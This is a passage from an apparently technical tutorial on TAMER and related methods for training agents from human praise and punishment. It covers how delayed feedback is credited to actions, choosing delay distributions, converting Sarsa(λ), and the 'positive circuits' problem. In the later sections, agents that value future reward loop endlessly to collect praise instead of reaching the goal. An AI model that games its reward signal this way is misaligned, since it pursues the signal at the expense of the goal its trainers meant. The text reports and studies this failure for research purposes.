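Early punishment can cause the opposite problem, where the agent abandons a good action because of one bad experience. On Nexi, Knox and colleagues reduced this risk by shrinking each past rating towards 0, and they shrank it more when the rated situation differed more from the current one. They scaled the robot's two features, its distance and angle to an object, so that the training values ran from 0 to 1. If two situations are 0.5 apart on this scale, a rating of −1 counts as −0.75, and if they are 1 apart, it counts as −0.5. The robot also used a separate model for each action, so punishing a left turn did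 not change its predictions for right turns.

Nexi broke ties by repeating its previous action, whereas the 2008 Tetris agent chose at random. Repeating the action reduced the number of action changes, which were hard for the trainer to time on a physical robot. It also meant that Nexi started with a random action and kept doing it until the trainer responded.

### When the trainer's knowledge runs out

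Choosing actions greedily works only if the trainer knows which actions to reward. Knox and Stone say that an agent needs some other way to explore if the trainer is unaware of some actions or doesn't know their value.

In Mountain Car, a trainer who has never played might not realize that the car has to back away from the goal to build up speed. She would praise it for accelerating right, towards the goal, and punish it for going left. The agent would learn what she taught it and never reach the top. Driving the car first, as some of Knox and Stone's trainers did, makes this mistake less likely.

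Random actions could help a trainer who hasn't thought of a good move but would recognize it when she saw it. They are less useful if she can't tell whether the move is good. A single random push to the left lasts a fraction of a second and looks like a mistake, so she would probably punish it. The agent would need to keep pushing left long enough for her to see the result, or also learn from environment reward.

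Each random exploratory action replaces the one with the highest predicted reward, so a designer should identify a specific gap in the trainer's knowledge before adding random actions.

### When features spoil the policy

A trainer can only teach what the reward model can represent, even if she knows exactly what she wants. If two placements have identical features, the model has to predict the same reward for both, so praising one and punishing the other only moves that prediction up and down.

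A linear model can also fail when the features contain the relevant information. Suppose a Tetris trainer likes a step of one block between two columns, because it leaves room for an S-shaped piece, but dislikes a step of two. She gives +1 for creating the first and −1 for creating the second. The model has only one weight, w, for the size of the step, so it predicts w for a step of one and 2w for a step of two. The weight that minimizes the squared error is −0.2. The agent therefore predicts −0.2 for the step she likes and 0 for leaving the columns level, so it chooses to leave them level. Adding a second feature that records whether the step is exactly one block would solve the problem.

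Knox and Stone suspected this kind of limitation in their 2008 Tetris agent. Other programs scored far higher with a linear combination of the same board features, so these features can support excellent play. But those programs searched directly for weights that produced good play, while TAMER looks for weights that predict the trainer's ratings. The weights with the smallest prediction error may rank the placements less well than another set would.

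They also thought the constant step size might be limiting the agent's performance, but they didn't test the two explanations separately. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone mention an improved agent whose final performance was "anecdotally five to ten times as high", but they don't say what they changed. The agents in the 2012 study used 46 features, but no published comparison isolates the effect of adding them.

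Features can also generalize too widely. The Mountain Car should usually accelerate in the direction it is moving, but slow movement to the right and slow movement to the left are close together in the state space. If the bumps are very wide, praise for accelerating right while moving right also raises the predicted reward for accelerating right while moving left, and the car may change direction too late. Narrower bumps would separate the two situations, but the trainer would have to give feedback in many more states.

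Knox and Stone expect models that generalize broadly to work best in TAMER, because trainers give little feedback. The example suggests a limit to broad generalization, so a designer should find where the correct action changes abruptly and make sure that the features differ enough on either side.

### Converting a reinforcement learner

Many researchers already have a reinforcement learner for the task they want to teach. Knox and Stone explain on the website for their 2009 paper how to convert one common type, Sarsa(λ) with a linear model, into a TAMER agent. This conversion is for slow tasks in which a person can see the agent's states and actions as they happen.

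Sarsa learns an action-value function Q. In its simplest form, it changes each weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) × fᵢ

where r is the environment reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The λ refers to eligibility traces, which let each update also change the values of earlier states and actions. Knox and Stone's conversion has six steps:

1. Set the discount factor γ to 0, so that the agent's estimate of later reward drops out of the update.
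2. Make the agent always choose the action with the highest value, for example by setting ε to 0.
3. Replace the environment reward r with the human reward h.
4. Skip the update when h is 0.
5. Remove the eligibility traces by setting λ to 0.
6. Consider lowering the step size α to 0.01 or less.

After these changes, the expression in brackets is h − Q(s, a) and Q replaces Ĥ, so the update is the same as in Algorithm 1. In standard Sarsa(λ), the traces decay by a factor of γλ at each step, so setting γ to 0 already removes them. Step 5 is still needed for programs that handle traces differently.

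Step 4 is easy to miss, because an ordinary reinforcement learner treats a reward of 0 as information. If a developer leaves this step out, every moment of silence will pull the agent's predictions towards 0. Step 6 also needs some care, since the effect of a given step size depends on the features.

Knox and Stone recommend starting with an agent that already learns the task well, because its features will be well tuned. This is convenient for Tetris or Mountain Car, where a program can calculate the score. For a task without a reward function, there may be no working reinforcement learner to convert, and the developer will have to tune the features using feedback from people. Even well-tuned features may need changes, because they were tuned to predict return, and a trainer's ratings may depend on distinctions that didn't affect the score.

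## Crediting delayed feedback to past actions

Algorithm 1 applies each signal to the agent's last action. In Mountain Car, where the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, that action is almost never the one the trainer was judging. Knox and Stone's 2009 paper therefore includes a second algorithm that divides each signal among several recent time steps.

The algorithm needs a delay distribution, which describes how long trainers take to respond to an event. It also assumes that each signal targets a single state-action pair. Knox and Stone accept that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, for example when a trainer praises a whole run up the hill. They expect these errors to do little harm because the algorithm spreads the credit over neighbouring steps.

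### Credit as a probability

A time step lasts from one choice of action to the next, and the trainer can see the action on the screen throughout. Suppose a step began b seconds before the signal and ended e seconds before it. If f is the density of the delay distribution, the step's credit is

c = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx

A past step's credit is the area under the delay curve between the time since the step ended and the time since it began. This area equals the probability that the trainer meant the signal for that step. The credits of all past steps add up to 1, because she must have meant one of them.

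For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used Uniform(0.2, 0.6), which makes every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely. A step's credit is then the part of it that lies in this window, divided by the window's length of 0.4 seconds. If the trainer presses a key exactly as one step ends, the four latest steps receive these credits:

| When the step took place | Time inside the window | Credit |
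|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the signal | 0 s | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The most recent step receives no credit, although Algorithm 1 would give it the whole signal. Agents that learn from environment reward usually give the most credit to their latest actions. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) describes the shape of a credit curve as a prior belief about how long after an action reward will arrive, and tests a short, delayed pulse as an alternative to favoring recent actions. The Mountain Car window is also a delayed pulse, but it reflects a belief about human response times.

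Knox and Stone set the delay density to zero for the first 0.2 seconds because they assume people can't respond faster. They cite William Hockley's 1984 measurements of how long people take to search a display or their memory. The whole distribution of response times moved later when Hockley added items to the display. When he added items to remember, the fastest responses hardly changed but the slow ones became slower. A delay distribution that fits one task may therefore fit another badly, even with the same trainer.

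The credits also depend on exactly when the trainer presses the key. If the press comes 75 milliseconds later than in the table, part of a new step has already passed, and the credits from newest to oldest are 0, 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875. As written, the 2009 algorithm collects feedback and reads the clock once per step, so a press can be up to 150 milliseconds old when the program processes it. If the program treats the press as having just happened, it credits actions up to one step too late. Recording a time stamp for each press avoids this error.

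### Fitting one weighted sum

Algorithm 2 in the 2009 paper multiplies the features of each recent step by its credit and adds them up. It then treats the result as a single example with the label h. For a linear model, this is the same as taking a weighted sum of the predictions:

error = h − (c₁Ĥ₁ + c₂Ĥ₂ + … + cₙĤₙ)

The agent changes its weights to reduce this error. Suppose it uses a tabular model, which stores a separate prediction for each state-action pair, and all predictions start at 0. The trainer presses "p", so h is 1. With a step size of 0.2, the three credited predictions rise to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075.

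If the agent trains on this one signal repeatedly, the predictions settle at about 0.73, 1.09 and 1.09. Their weighted sum is then 1, which equals the trainer's rating, so the error is zero. The last two predictions exceed the rating because the first is below it.

Many other combinations of predictions fit the signal equally well. Predictions of 1, 3 and −1 give 0.25 + 1.125 − 0.375, which is also 1. The agent would make no correction, even though it predicts disapproval for a step that was as likely as any to have earned the praise. Signals that cover a different mixture of steps can reveal the mistake, but a trainer may not give many of them.

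This problem is smaller while the car repeats the same action. If it accelerates right through three similar states, the three steps have almost the same features and therefore almost the same predictions. Their weighted sum can equal 1 only if each prediction is close to 1. The algorithm is more likely to assign credit incorrectly around a change of direction, when timing matters most in Mountain Car.

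The program must also make the credits add up to 1. If the trainer presses a key 0.3 seconds after training begins, only two steps exist, with credits of 0 and 0.25, and the rest of the probability falls on a time before the agent had acted. Unless the program rescales the credits, it will push its prediction for the second step towards 4, because 0.25 × 4 = 1.

A similar error can occur at the end of an episode. Praise for reaching the hilltop may arrive after the car has returned to the valley. If the program clears its history at that point, the praise can go only to the first moves of the next attempt. The program should keep the last steps of the finished episode until they are too old to receive credit.

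### Adding up shares of each signal

Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, and Knox and Stone's 2014 article use a different method called aggregate reward. Each step starts with a label of 0. When a signal arrives, the program multiplies h by each step's credit and adds the result to that step's label. Once no further signal can affect a step, the agent trains on it as an ordinary example.

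After the single press in Mountain Car, the four labels are 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. If the trainer presses "p" again 150 milliseconds later, each step is now one place further back in the window:

| Step, newest first at the first press | Share of first press | Share of second press | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

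The labels add up to 2, one for each press, so pressing faster produces a stronger reward. During a long stretch of good driving, the average label is 0.3 per step if the trainer presses twice a second and 0.6 if she presses four times a second. Knox and Stone told the trainers in their 2014 experiments that the rate of feedback determined its strength.

In Algorithm 2, the second press instead creates another example with the label 1, so the agent learns faster but the target is still 1. Only presses within the same time step add up to a larger label. A designer who tells trainers to press quickly for emphasis should check how the program handles quick presses.

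The weakness of aggregate reward is that a step's label also depends on what the trainer thought of neighbouring steps. A mediocre move during a burst of praise could receive 0.75, while a better move in the same state receives 0.375 from a single press. If the second press had been "n", equal shares of praise and punishment would have cancelled out, giving the third step a label of 0 and leaving the agent with no record that the trainer had responded twice.

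The agent also has to wait before it can learn. With Uniform(0.2, 0.6), a step can still receive credit until 0.6 seconds after it ends. With a window that reaches back four seconds, the agent waits four seconds and may repeat a bad move before it learns from the first punishment. Algorithm 2 instead updates the model as soon as a signal arrives.

### Weighting the error for each step

Warnell and colleagues use the same probabilities in Deep TAMER but apply them to the errors. For each recent step, the loss is

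w(Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the step's credit. If the Mountain Car agent trained on the single "p" in this way, all three credited predictions would move towards 1. The steps with a credit of 0.375 would get there faster than the step with 0.25.

This loss has a simple interpretation under the single-target assumption. Added up over all the steps, it is the squared error the agent should expect when it doesn't know which step the trainer meant. Algorithm 2 first averages the predictions and then squares the error. If the credits add up to 1, the two are related by

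Σw(Ĥ − h)² = (h − ΣwĤ)² + the variance of the predictions

where the variance also uses the credits as weights. The combination of 1, 3 and −1 had no error under Algorithm 2, but its loss here is 3, all of which comes from the variance. Deep TAMER would therefore correct the prediction of −1.

| Credit for one press of "p" | Prediction under Algorithm 2 | Prediction under aggregate reward | Prediction under Deep TAMER's loss |
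|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 1.09 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 1.09 | 0.375 | 1 |

These are the values that a tabular model would reach if it trained on the one signal repeatedly.

Training with Deep TAMER's loss can also produce high reward predictions for the wrong actions. A step with a 1% chance of being the target has the same label as one with a 90% chance, so with enough training on a single praise signal, both predictions would reach 1. Only other signals can separate them. If an irrelevant action falls in the window for 30 praises and 10 punishments, always with the same credit, its prediction settles at 0.5, the average of those signals. A harmful action that usually comes just before a good one could also get a high prediction, unless the trainer punishes it often enough to lower the average.

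Warnell and colleagues suggest that separate errors better match the idea that a signal applies to individual state-action pairs. Their experiment doesn't isolate this choice, because the original TAMER agent they compared with Deep TAMER had both a different loss and a linear model. The paper's formula for the original TAMER's loss also mistakenly squares the prediction instead of the whole difference between h and the weighted sum.

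### Whether silence counts as zero

Algorithm 2, like Algorithm 1, makes no update when h is 0. With aggregate reward, a step that receives no signal still has a label of 0, and the designer can choose whether the program discards that label or trains on it.

Knox and Stone handled steps without feedback in two ways in their 2014 article. In a grid-world task, the agent updated its model at every step, with or without feedback. When they fitted models to old Mountain Car training logs, they updated only where the trainer had given reward, following a "reward-only" condition from the dissertation. The tasks and delay distributions differed, so these experiments can't show which method is better.

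The model's predictions depend on how the agent treats steps where the trainer is silent. Suppose a trainer praises action A every time and action B one time in four, and each response is labeled 1. If the agent skips the silent steps, the model predicts 1 for both actions. If the agent trains on them as zeros, the model predicts 1 for A and about 0.25 for B. The second result is better if silence means the trainer was less impressed, but not if she got tired of praising B.

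Training on zeros also helps correct credit given to the wrong step. In Mountain Car, a neutral move just before a well-timed reversal may receive part of the praise. If the agent later repeats the neutral move and gets no feedback, a label of 0 lowers the predicted reward for that move. An agent that doesn't train on steps without feedback keeps the inflated prediction until the trainer gives feedback on that move.

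However, zeros also lower the predictions for good moves when a satisfied trainer goes quiet. If each update moves a prediction a fifth of the way to zero, seven silent steps lower a prediction of 0.8 to about 0.17, and the agent switches to a worse move with a prediction of 0.2. A designer who trains on silence should therefore add a way to stop learning when the trainer leaves or is happy with the agent.

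### When trainers wait for the result

Warnell and colleagues tested two delay distributions on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and may then make it spin once on its way to the pins. Nine trainers used an agent with a uniform distribution, and eight used one with a Gamma(2.0, 0.28) distribution, which Knox and Stone had given as an example in 2009. Average scores were better with the uniform distribution.

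Warnell and colleagues think this was because trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall. The signal usually came between two and four seconds after the relevant throw or spin. The gamma distribution peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. Only about 0.6% of its probability lies beyond two seconds, compared with about 53% for Uniform(0.2, 4).

The game runs at about 20 steps a second. For an action in a time step centred three seconds before the signal, the uniform distribution gives a credit of about 0.013, about 300 times as much as the gamma. The gamma gives most of its credit to the agent's actions in the last second before the signal, when the ball was already near the pins, so even a trainer with perfect judgement would mostly be labelling actions that made no difference.

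The uniform distribution gives equal credit to 76 steps, although only one or two may have determined the result of the throw. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, so each step gets credit from about three signals. The agent has to compare many throws to learn which actions are being praised or punished. A narrower distribution from two to four seconds would nearly double the credit for the important actions, but Warnell and colleagues did not test one.

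Knox and Stone give the lower bound of the uniform distribution as 0.2 seconds when describing the method and 0.28 seconds when reporting this test. The difference hardly matters here, since about 54% of the probability lies beyond two seconds if the bound is 0.28. The gamma distribution is similarly ambiguous. They say they always exclude delays below 0.2 seconds, but an unmodified Gamma(2.0, 0.28) has about 16% of its probability below that point. Shifting the whole curve 0.2 seconds later would still leave only about 1.2% beyond two seconds.

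With eight or nine people per group and no reported significance test, the experiment provides little evidence about the size of the difference. It does show that reaction time alone can be a poor guide to the delay. TAMER assumes that a trainer needs only a moment to judge an action, which is true if she can foresee its result, but in Bowling many trainers waited to see the result.

### Newer systems and spoken feedback

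*CREW* (2024), a paper on a platform for research on human-AI teams, includes a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, such as steering by any angle. The designer must still supply a credit assignment window. As in Deep TAMER, the program stores every recent state-action pair whose weight for the new signal is non-zero.

In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied spoken feedback, which could provide a more graded signal than two keys. They report preliminary evidence that agents can learn better when the learning algorithm takes into account prosody (the way someone speaks, including pitch and loudness).

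In the main study by Knierim and colleagues, 14 people taught what they thought was an agent by saying only "yes" or "no". Each teacher had a partner who controlled the agent without knowing its task. Loudness differed significantly between the two words for 13 of the 14 teachers, and "no" was generally louder. The researchers also tested whether loudness correlated with each action's advantage, which measures how its expected return compares with that of the best action. This correlation was significant for only three teachers.

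Loudness may be a poor substitute for a rating of how good an action is. Speech also makes the delay harder to define, because a word takes time to say and the program takes time to recognize it. Time-stamping the start of the word would exclude both times from the delay.

### Choosing a delay distribution

Knox and Stone explain their lower limit of 0.2 seconds but not the upper limit of 0.6 seconds they used for Mountain Car. A designer with a new task could choose the limits as follows:

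1. Watch a few people train the agent and ask what they were responding to. If they wait for a result, include the time it takes to appear.
2. Show them a scripted agent that makes obvious mistakes at known times, and record how long they take to respond to each one.
3. Choose a distribution that covers nearly all of these delays. If trainers respond to some moves at once and to others only after the result, combine two distributions.
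4. Calculate the credits for a typical signal by hand, and check that the intended action receives a useful share.
5. Save the training logs with time stamps, fit models with several distributions, and compare how well they predict signals that were left out of the fitting.

The last step doesn't need new trainers. For their 2014 article, Knox and Stone fitted 19 Mountain Car models to logs from the 2009 experiment, going through each log 100 times. But the distribution used in the original experiment affected how the agent behaved, and therefore what the trainers responded to, so a distribution that seems better on the old logs still needs to be tested with people.

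The fourth step can show how much the trainer's response time can vary before the agent credits the wrong move. The grid-world agent from the same article moved every 800 milliseconds and used delays from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. A move receives full credit if the trainer presses a key between 0.4 and 0.95 seconds after it begins. If she presses the key 1.2 seconds after the move begins, all the credit goes to the next move.

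It is usually safer to start with a window that is too wide than one that is too narrow. A wide window adds irrelevant actions to the training data, but their effects may average out over many signals. If a narrow window misses the intended action, more signals of the same kind won't help. The designer can narrow the window once enough measured delays show which part is unnecessary.

The agent's mistakes can show whether the delays assumed in the distribution are too short or too long. Suppose the car accelerates in the wrong direction and then corrects itself, and the trainer presses "n" 0.7 seconds after the last bad move. If the distribution covers only delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the whole punishment falls on the correction. The assumed delays are probably too short if punishing a mistake makes the agent less likely to correct it, and probably too long if it makes the agent abandon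 good moves that come before the mistake.

If the credit window is too wide, the model predicts similar rewards for different actions in the same state, even after the trainer has clearly favoured one of them. Weak features or inconsistent feedback can have the same effect, so the designer should check which actions received credit for a few feedback signals before changing the delay distribution. No delay distribution will help if the trainer is responding to a move she expects but the agent hasn't made, because the program can credit only past actions.

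## Why the agent ignores future reward, and what that costs

A TAMER agent considers only the human reward predicted for its present action. With a good reward model, it could instead plan by adding up the reward it expects over the next hundred steps and taking the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. Knox and Stone's experiments support ignoring future reward in tasks that end at a goal, because an agent that looks further ahead can often collect more praise by staying away from the goal. The drawback is that a myopic agent learns which moves the trainer likes but not what those moves lead to.

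### When the highest rating is the right choice

An agent that maximizes return values an action by

Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the return the agent expects from there. When γ is 0, the second term disappears and Q(s, a) equals Ĥ(s, a). The reward model is then also the action-value function, so the agent has nothing more to learn once it has fitted the model. As Knox and Stone point out in their 2014 article, supervised learning also has better-developed tools than reinforcement learning for choosing features and comparing models.

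Whether the agent then behaves well depends on the trainer's ratings. Let Q* be the true long-term value of an action in the task she has in mind. If, in every state, the action with the highest H also has the highest Q*, the greedy choice is always correct, because each action is the first step of an optimal plan.

The grid robot is three moves from the goal and has to get there as soon as possible. If each move counts as −1, stepping towards the goal has a long-term value of −3, bumping into a wall −4 and stepping away −5. A trainer who rates these moves +1, 0 and −1 puts them in the same order, so the robot makes the right move without knowing how far away the goal is.

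Her ratings here are the long-term values plus 4. One square further from the goal, the values are −4, −5 and −6, so the same ratings are the values plus 5. This difference doesn't matter to a myopic agent, because adding any amount c(s) that depends only on the state to H(s, a) leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A trainer can therefore rate generously in one corridor and strictly in another without changing what the robot does.

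But the amount must be the same for every action in a state. If a trainer rates a bad move while in a good mood and a good move while in a bad mood, she may still rate the bad move higher.

When γ is above 0, even adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the state can change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can choose which states to visit. If the trainer adds 2 to her rating of every action in one room, the return from staying there forever rises by 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99.

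### A loop with a higher return than the goal

Even a sensible way of giving praise can make an agent avoid the goal. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an owner who wants her dog to follow a path into the house and gives it a biscuit for each step towards the door. A dog that takes each biscuit as a sign of the correct move will end up in the house, but a dog that maximizes biscuits will walk back and forth along the path, because each step back lets it earn another biscuit.

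If a biscuit counts as +1 and a step back as 0, walking back and forth earns an average of 0.5 per step. Suppose the door is 19 steps away and the task ends there. Treating the loop as a steady 0.5 per step, the two returns are

path: (1 − γ¹⁹) / (1 − γ)

loop: 0.5 / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Return from the path | Return from the loop |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 0.964 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
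| 0.99 | 17.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 19 | infinite |

The returns are equal when γ¹⁹ is 0.5, at a γ of about 0.964. Above that, an agent that maximizes return chooses the loop, even though each step of the path earns twice as much reward as a step of the loop.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a repeatable loop of behaviour whose total human reward is above zero. At γ = 1, repeating the loop forever gives an infinite return, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can outweigh it.

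The table compares the two plans from the start of the path. Closer to the goal, less reward remains on the path, so the loop becomes the better choice at a lower γ. One step from the door, going in earns 1, while turning back into the loop earns 0.5/(1 − γ), which is higher for any γ above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the agent may therefore walk most of the way and then circle in front of the door. The trainer could give a larger reward for going in, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be more than 50.

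### How much trainers praise

Positive circuits are likely if trainers praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone added up the signals from 27 Tetris trainers and 19 Mountain Car trainers in the TAMER experiments, and 45 of the 46 gave more positive than negative reward. The other gave equal amounts. Good play doesn't fully explain this, because the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even 10 lines a game also gave more praise than punishment.

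In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study, 69.8% of each participant's signals were positive on average. Most of the 18 participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Several said they believed the agent would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal also suggest that people stopped punishing because the robot did not visibly react to punishment. This explanation fits TAMER less well, since a TAMER agent can change its behaviour after a single key press.

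A positive total does not prove that a positive circuit exists, because all the praise could fall on the route to the goal. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested for positive circuits directly. In the study, 39 people were asked to teach virtual dogs on a small grid to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. They rated each move from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). One sequence of six moves led up the path and back to the start through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people, the ratings of these moves added up to more than zero, with an average total of +1.20.

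Each move in this experiment came from a separate trial, and the instructions described 24 different dogs, so nobody watched one dog walk the whole loop. In a second experiment, 37 people taught a single dog over eight game "days", and on the last day it walked the whole loop. People gave less reward when they could see the loop, but 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total, and the average was +0.67.

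The participants seemed to think that dogs consider future reward. In the first experiment, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. This supports Ho and colleagues' view that people use reward to tell the learner whether an action is correct, even if they know the learner likes rewards.

In the second experiment, trainers gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved. These rewards fell between the third and eighth days but stayed positive. This is compatible with Knox and Stone's conjecture that trainers raise their standards, although some of the decline could be boredom. A myopic agent can still choose the correct step when rewards shrink, as long as that step has the highest rating.

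Some trainers give feedback that even a myopic agent can't use to choose the right action. In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues identified a group of 17 people who tended to reward the dog for being in a permitted place. They praised the dog on the path even when it was walking away from the house. If a trainer praises walking toward the house and walking away from it equally, Ĥ will be the same for both, and setting γ to 0 won't help the agent choose between them.

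### Raising γ with stored Mountain Car models

Knox and Stone isolated the effect of γ by freezing the 19 reward models they had fitted to the 2009 Mountain Car logs. They then trained a reinforcement learner at 15 values of γ, from 0 to 1, using each model's predictions as the reward. The learner was a version of Sarsa(λ) that also searched up to three steps ahead. It trained for 4,000 episodes, each ending at the hilltop or after 400 steps, and Knox and Stone measured its performance over the last 500.

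At γ = 1, the car never reached the hilltop in the measured episodes with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it never did with 18 of them. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit of states.

The failure was sometimes delayed. At γ = 1, the agents performed well for a while, then their performance quickly dropped to the minimum. A developer who stopped the test during the good period would have concluded that the agent worked.

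This experiment isolates the effect of γ because the reward model stays the same. But it may be unfair to agents that look ahead, because the trainers had taught myopic agents and might have given different feedback to an agent that planned. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each agent used the γ being tested while people trained it.

### VI-TAMER and the grid-world experiment

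The agent for this second experiment had to plan with a reward model that changed whenever the trainer pressed a key. Knox and Stone later named it VI-TAMER. It fits Ĥ in the same way as TAMER but replaces the action selector with value iteration, a standard planning method. The planner stores a value V for every state and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← the largest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a

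To do this, the planner must know the transition function. If an action can have several outcomes, it uses their average value.

Moving into a wall in the grid world leaves the robot where it is, so even a single action can form a loop. If the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for such a move and γ is 0.9, the first update gives the square a value of 0.5, the second 0.95 and the third about 1.36, and further updates bring it closer to 5. At γ = 1, the value rises by 0.5 with each update, without limit.

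The grid has 30 squares, and the shortest route from start to goal takes 19 moves. The robot moves every 800 milliseconds, and VI-TAMER updates every square about 40 times between moves. This keeps VI-TAMER close to the best policy for the current reward model, so Knox and Stone could be fairly confident that failures came from the choice of γ. At γ = 0, VI-TAMER chooses the same actions as TAMER.

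Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The trainers first steered the robot to the goal themselves three times and then had a practice session. They could decide what to reward. The recorded training session ended after the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps (about four minutes).

| Discount factor γ | Trainers analysed | Full success compared with γ = 0 |
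|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | p = 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | p = 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | no test reported |
| 1 | 7 | p = 0.0006 |

Full success, meaning reaching the goal all five times, became less common as γ rose. The groups are too small to show whether γ = 0.7 is slightly worse than γ = 0. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, even with 17 people.

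At high γ, agents that received more praise did worse. Knox and Stone found that in each group, the trainers whose agents never reached the goal had a ratio of positive to negative reward above a certain threshold, and the other trainers were below it. This threshold was lower when γ was higher. The link between praise and failure would be hard to explain without positive circuits.

After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 reward models for positive circuits, and 35 of them (83.3%) had at least one. The preview in their 2014 article gives 86.6%, which doesn't match this count. Of the seven models without a positive circuit, one came from the group at γ = 0.7 and two from each group with a higher γ, so all ten models trained at γ = 0 had one. The group at γ = 0 was still the most successful, because a myopic agent never adds up the reward from a loop.

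### What a myopic agent doesn't learn

A trainer can teach a myopic agent a policy but can't communicate the goal behind it, so she has to judge moves throughout the grid. Knox and Stone describe this as micromanaging the agent. If the agent used a planner with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it could find the whole route from a single reward at the goal, once its model had learned that reward.

An agent that knows the goal might also find a better route than the trainer knows. For example, a Mountain Car trainer who didn't know that the car must back up could reward it only for reaching the hilltop, and a planning agent could work out how to get there.

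These advantages are useless if the agent circles forever. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried to keep the advantages by changing what happens at the goal.

### Making the goal lead back to the start

In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends all further reward. Because trainers tend to praise, an agent that reaches the goal loses the praise it could have received by continuing. Knox and Stone made the grid world a continuing task by treating arrival at the goal as a move to the starting square, so the agent could follow the route again and collect more praise.

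In the earlier example, repeating the 19-step path now earns a reward of 1 on every step, so its return is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this is 100, compared with 50 for the loop. The path is better at every γ below 1. At γ = 1, the path and the loop both have infinite returns, so the agent can't use the returns to choose between them.

Adding the same amount to every reward also no longer changes the best policy. If the trainer added 3 to every rating, the path would yield 4 per step and the loop 3.5, so the path would still be better. In the episodic version at γ = 0.99, the same change would raise the path's return from 17.4 to about 70 and the loop's from 50 to 350.

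This solution can fail when a loop earns more reward per step than the path. If the trainer stops praising a route the robot has mastered, and the agent treats silence as 0, the predicted reward for the route could fall to 0.3 per step. An old loop with a predicted reward of 0.5 per step would then look better, until the trainer punished the robot for following it.

Knox and Stone recruited 25 new trainers for each of the same five values of γ and analysed 107 of the 125. Success no longer declined as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. The success rate was highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 12 of 23 at γ = 1. That difference was marginally significant (p = 0.0574), and no other pair of groups differed significantly.

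According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time a live trainer had reliably taught an agent that valued reward far into the future. The result shows only that γ = 0.99 no longer did worse than γ = 0 for learning the route, not that it did better.

As expected, trainers who gave a higher proportion of positive reward again had more successful agents in the three groups with γ of 0.9 or less. At γ = 0.99 and 1, the relationship was positive but not significant.

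### Testing the agents on a blocked route

Knox and Stone then tested whether successfully trained agents had learned more than the route. They started each agent from ten different squares off the best path and gave it 100 steps to reach the goal each time. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents succeeded from all ten squares. Agents trained at lower values of γ succeeded less often, but they may also have had less experience of those squares during training.

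The second test changed the task more. Knox and Stone blocked the best route with an obstacle two squares below the goal. They also set the predicted reward for the two moves into the obstacle's square to 0, because the trainer had never rated the new situation.

At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents still reached the goal within 100 steps. One of 14 did at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, but none did at γ = 0 or 0.7. Knox and Stone report no significance test for these numbers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9.

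A myopic agent fails here because it compares only the immediate predicted rewards of its moves. Suppose the trainer praised every move along the old route and punished every departure from it. When the robot reaches the obstacle, the blocked move has a predicted reward of 0 and the alternatives are negative, so it keeps pushing against the obstacle. Even if it stepped away, it would move back because of the ratings on the next square. A planner can take a few moves with negative predicted reward to reach the praised moves past the obstacle.

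More than half of the agents at γ = 0.99 also failed, even though their trainers had successfully taught them the original route. A trainer who praises each correct move may still teach the agent only a policy, whatever γ the agent uses. The successful agents also relied on a planner with a model of the grid, and such a model would not be available in many real tasks.

### Why planning near the current state failed

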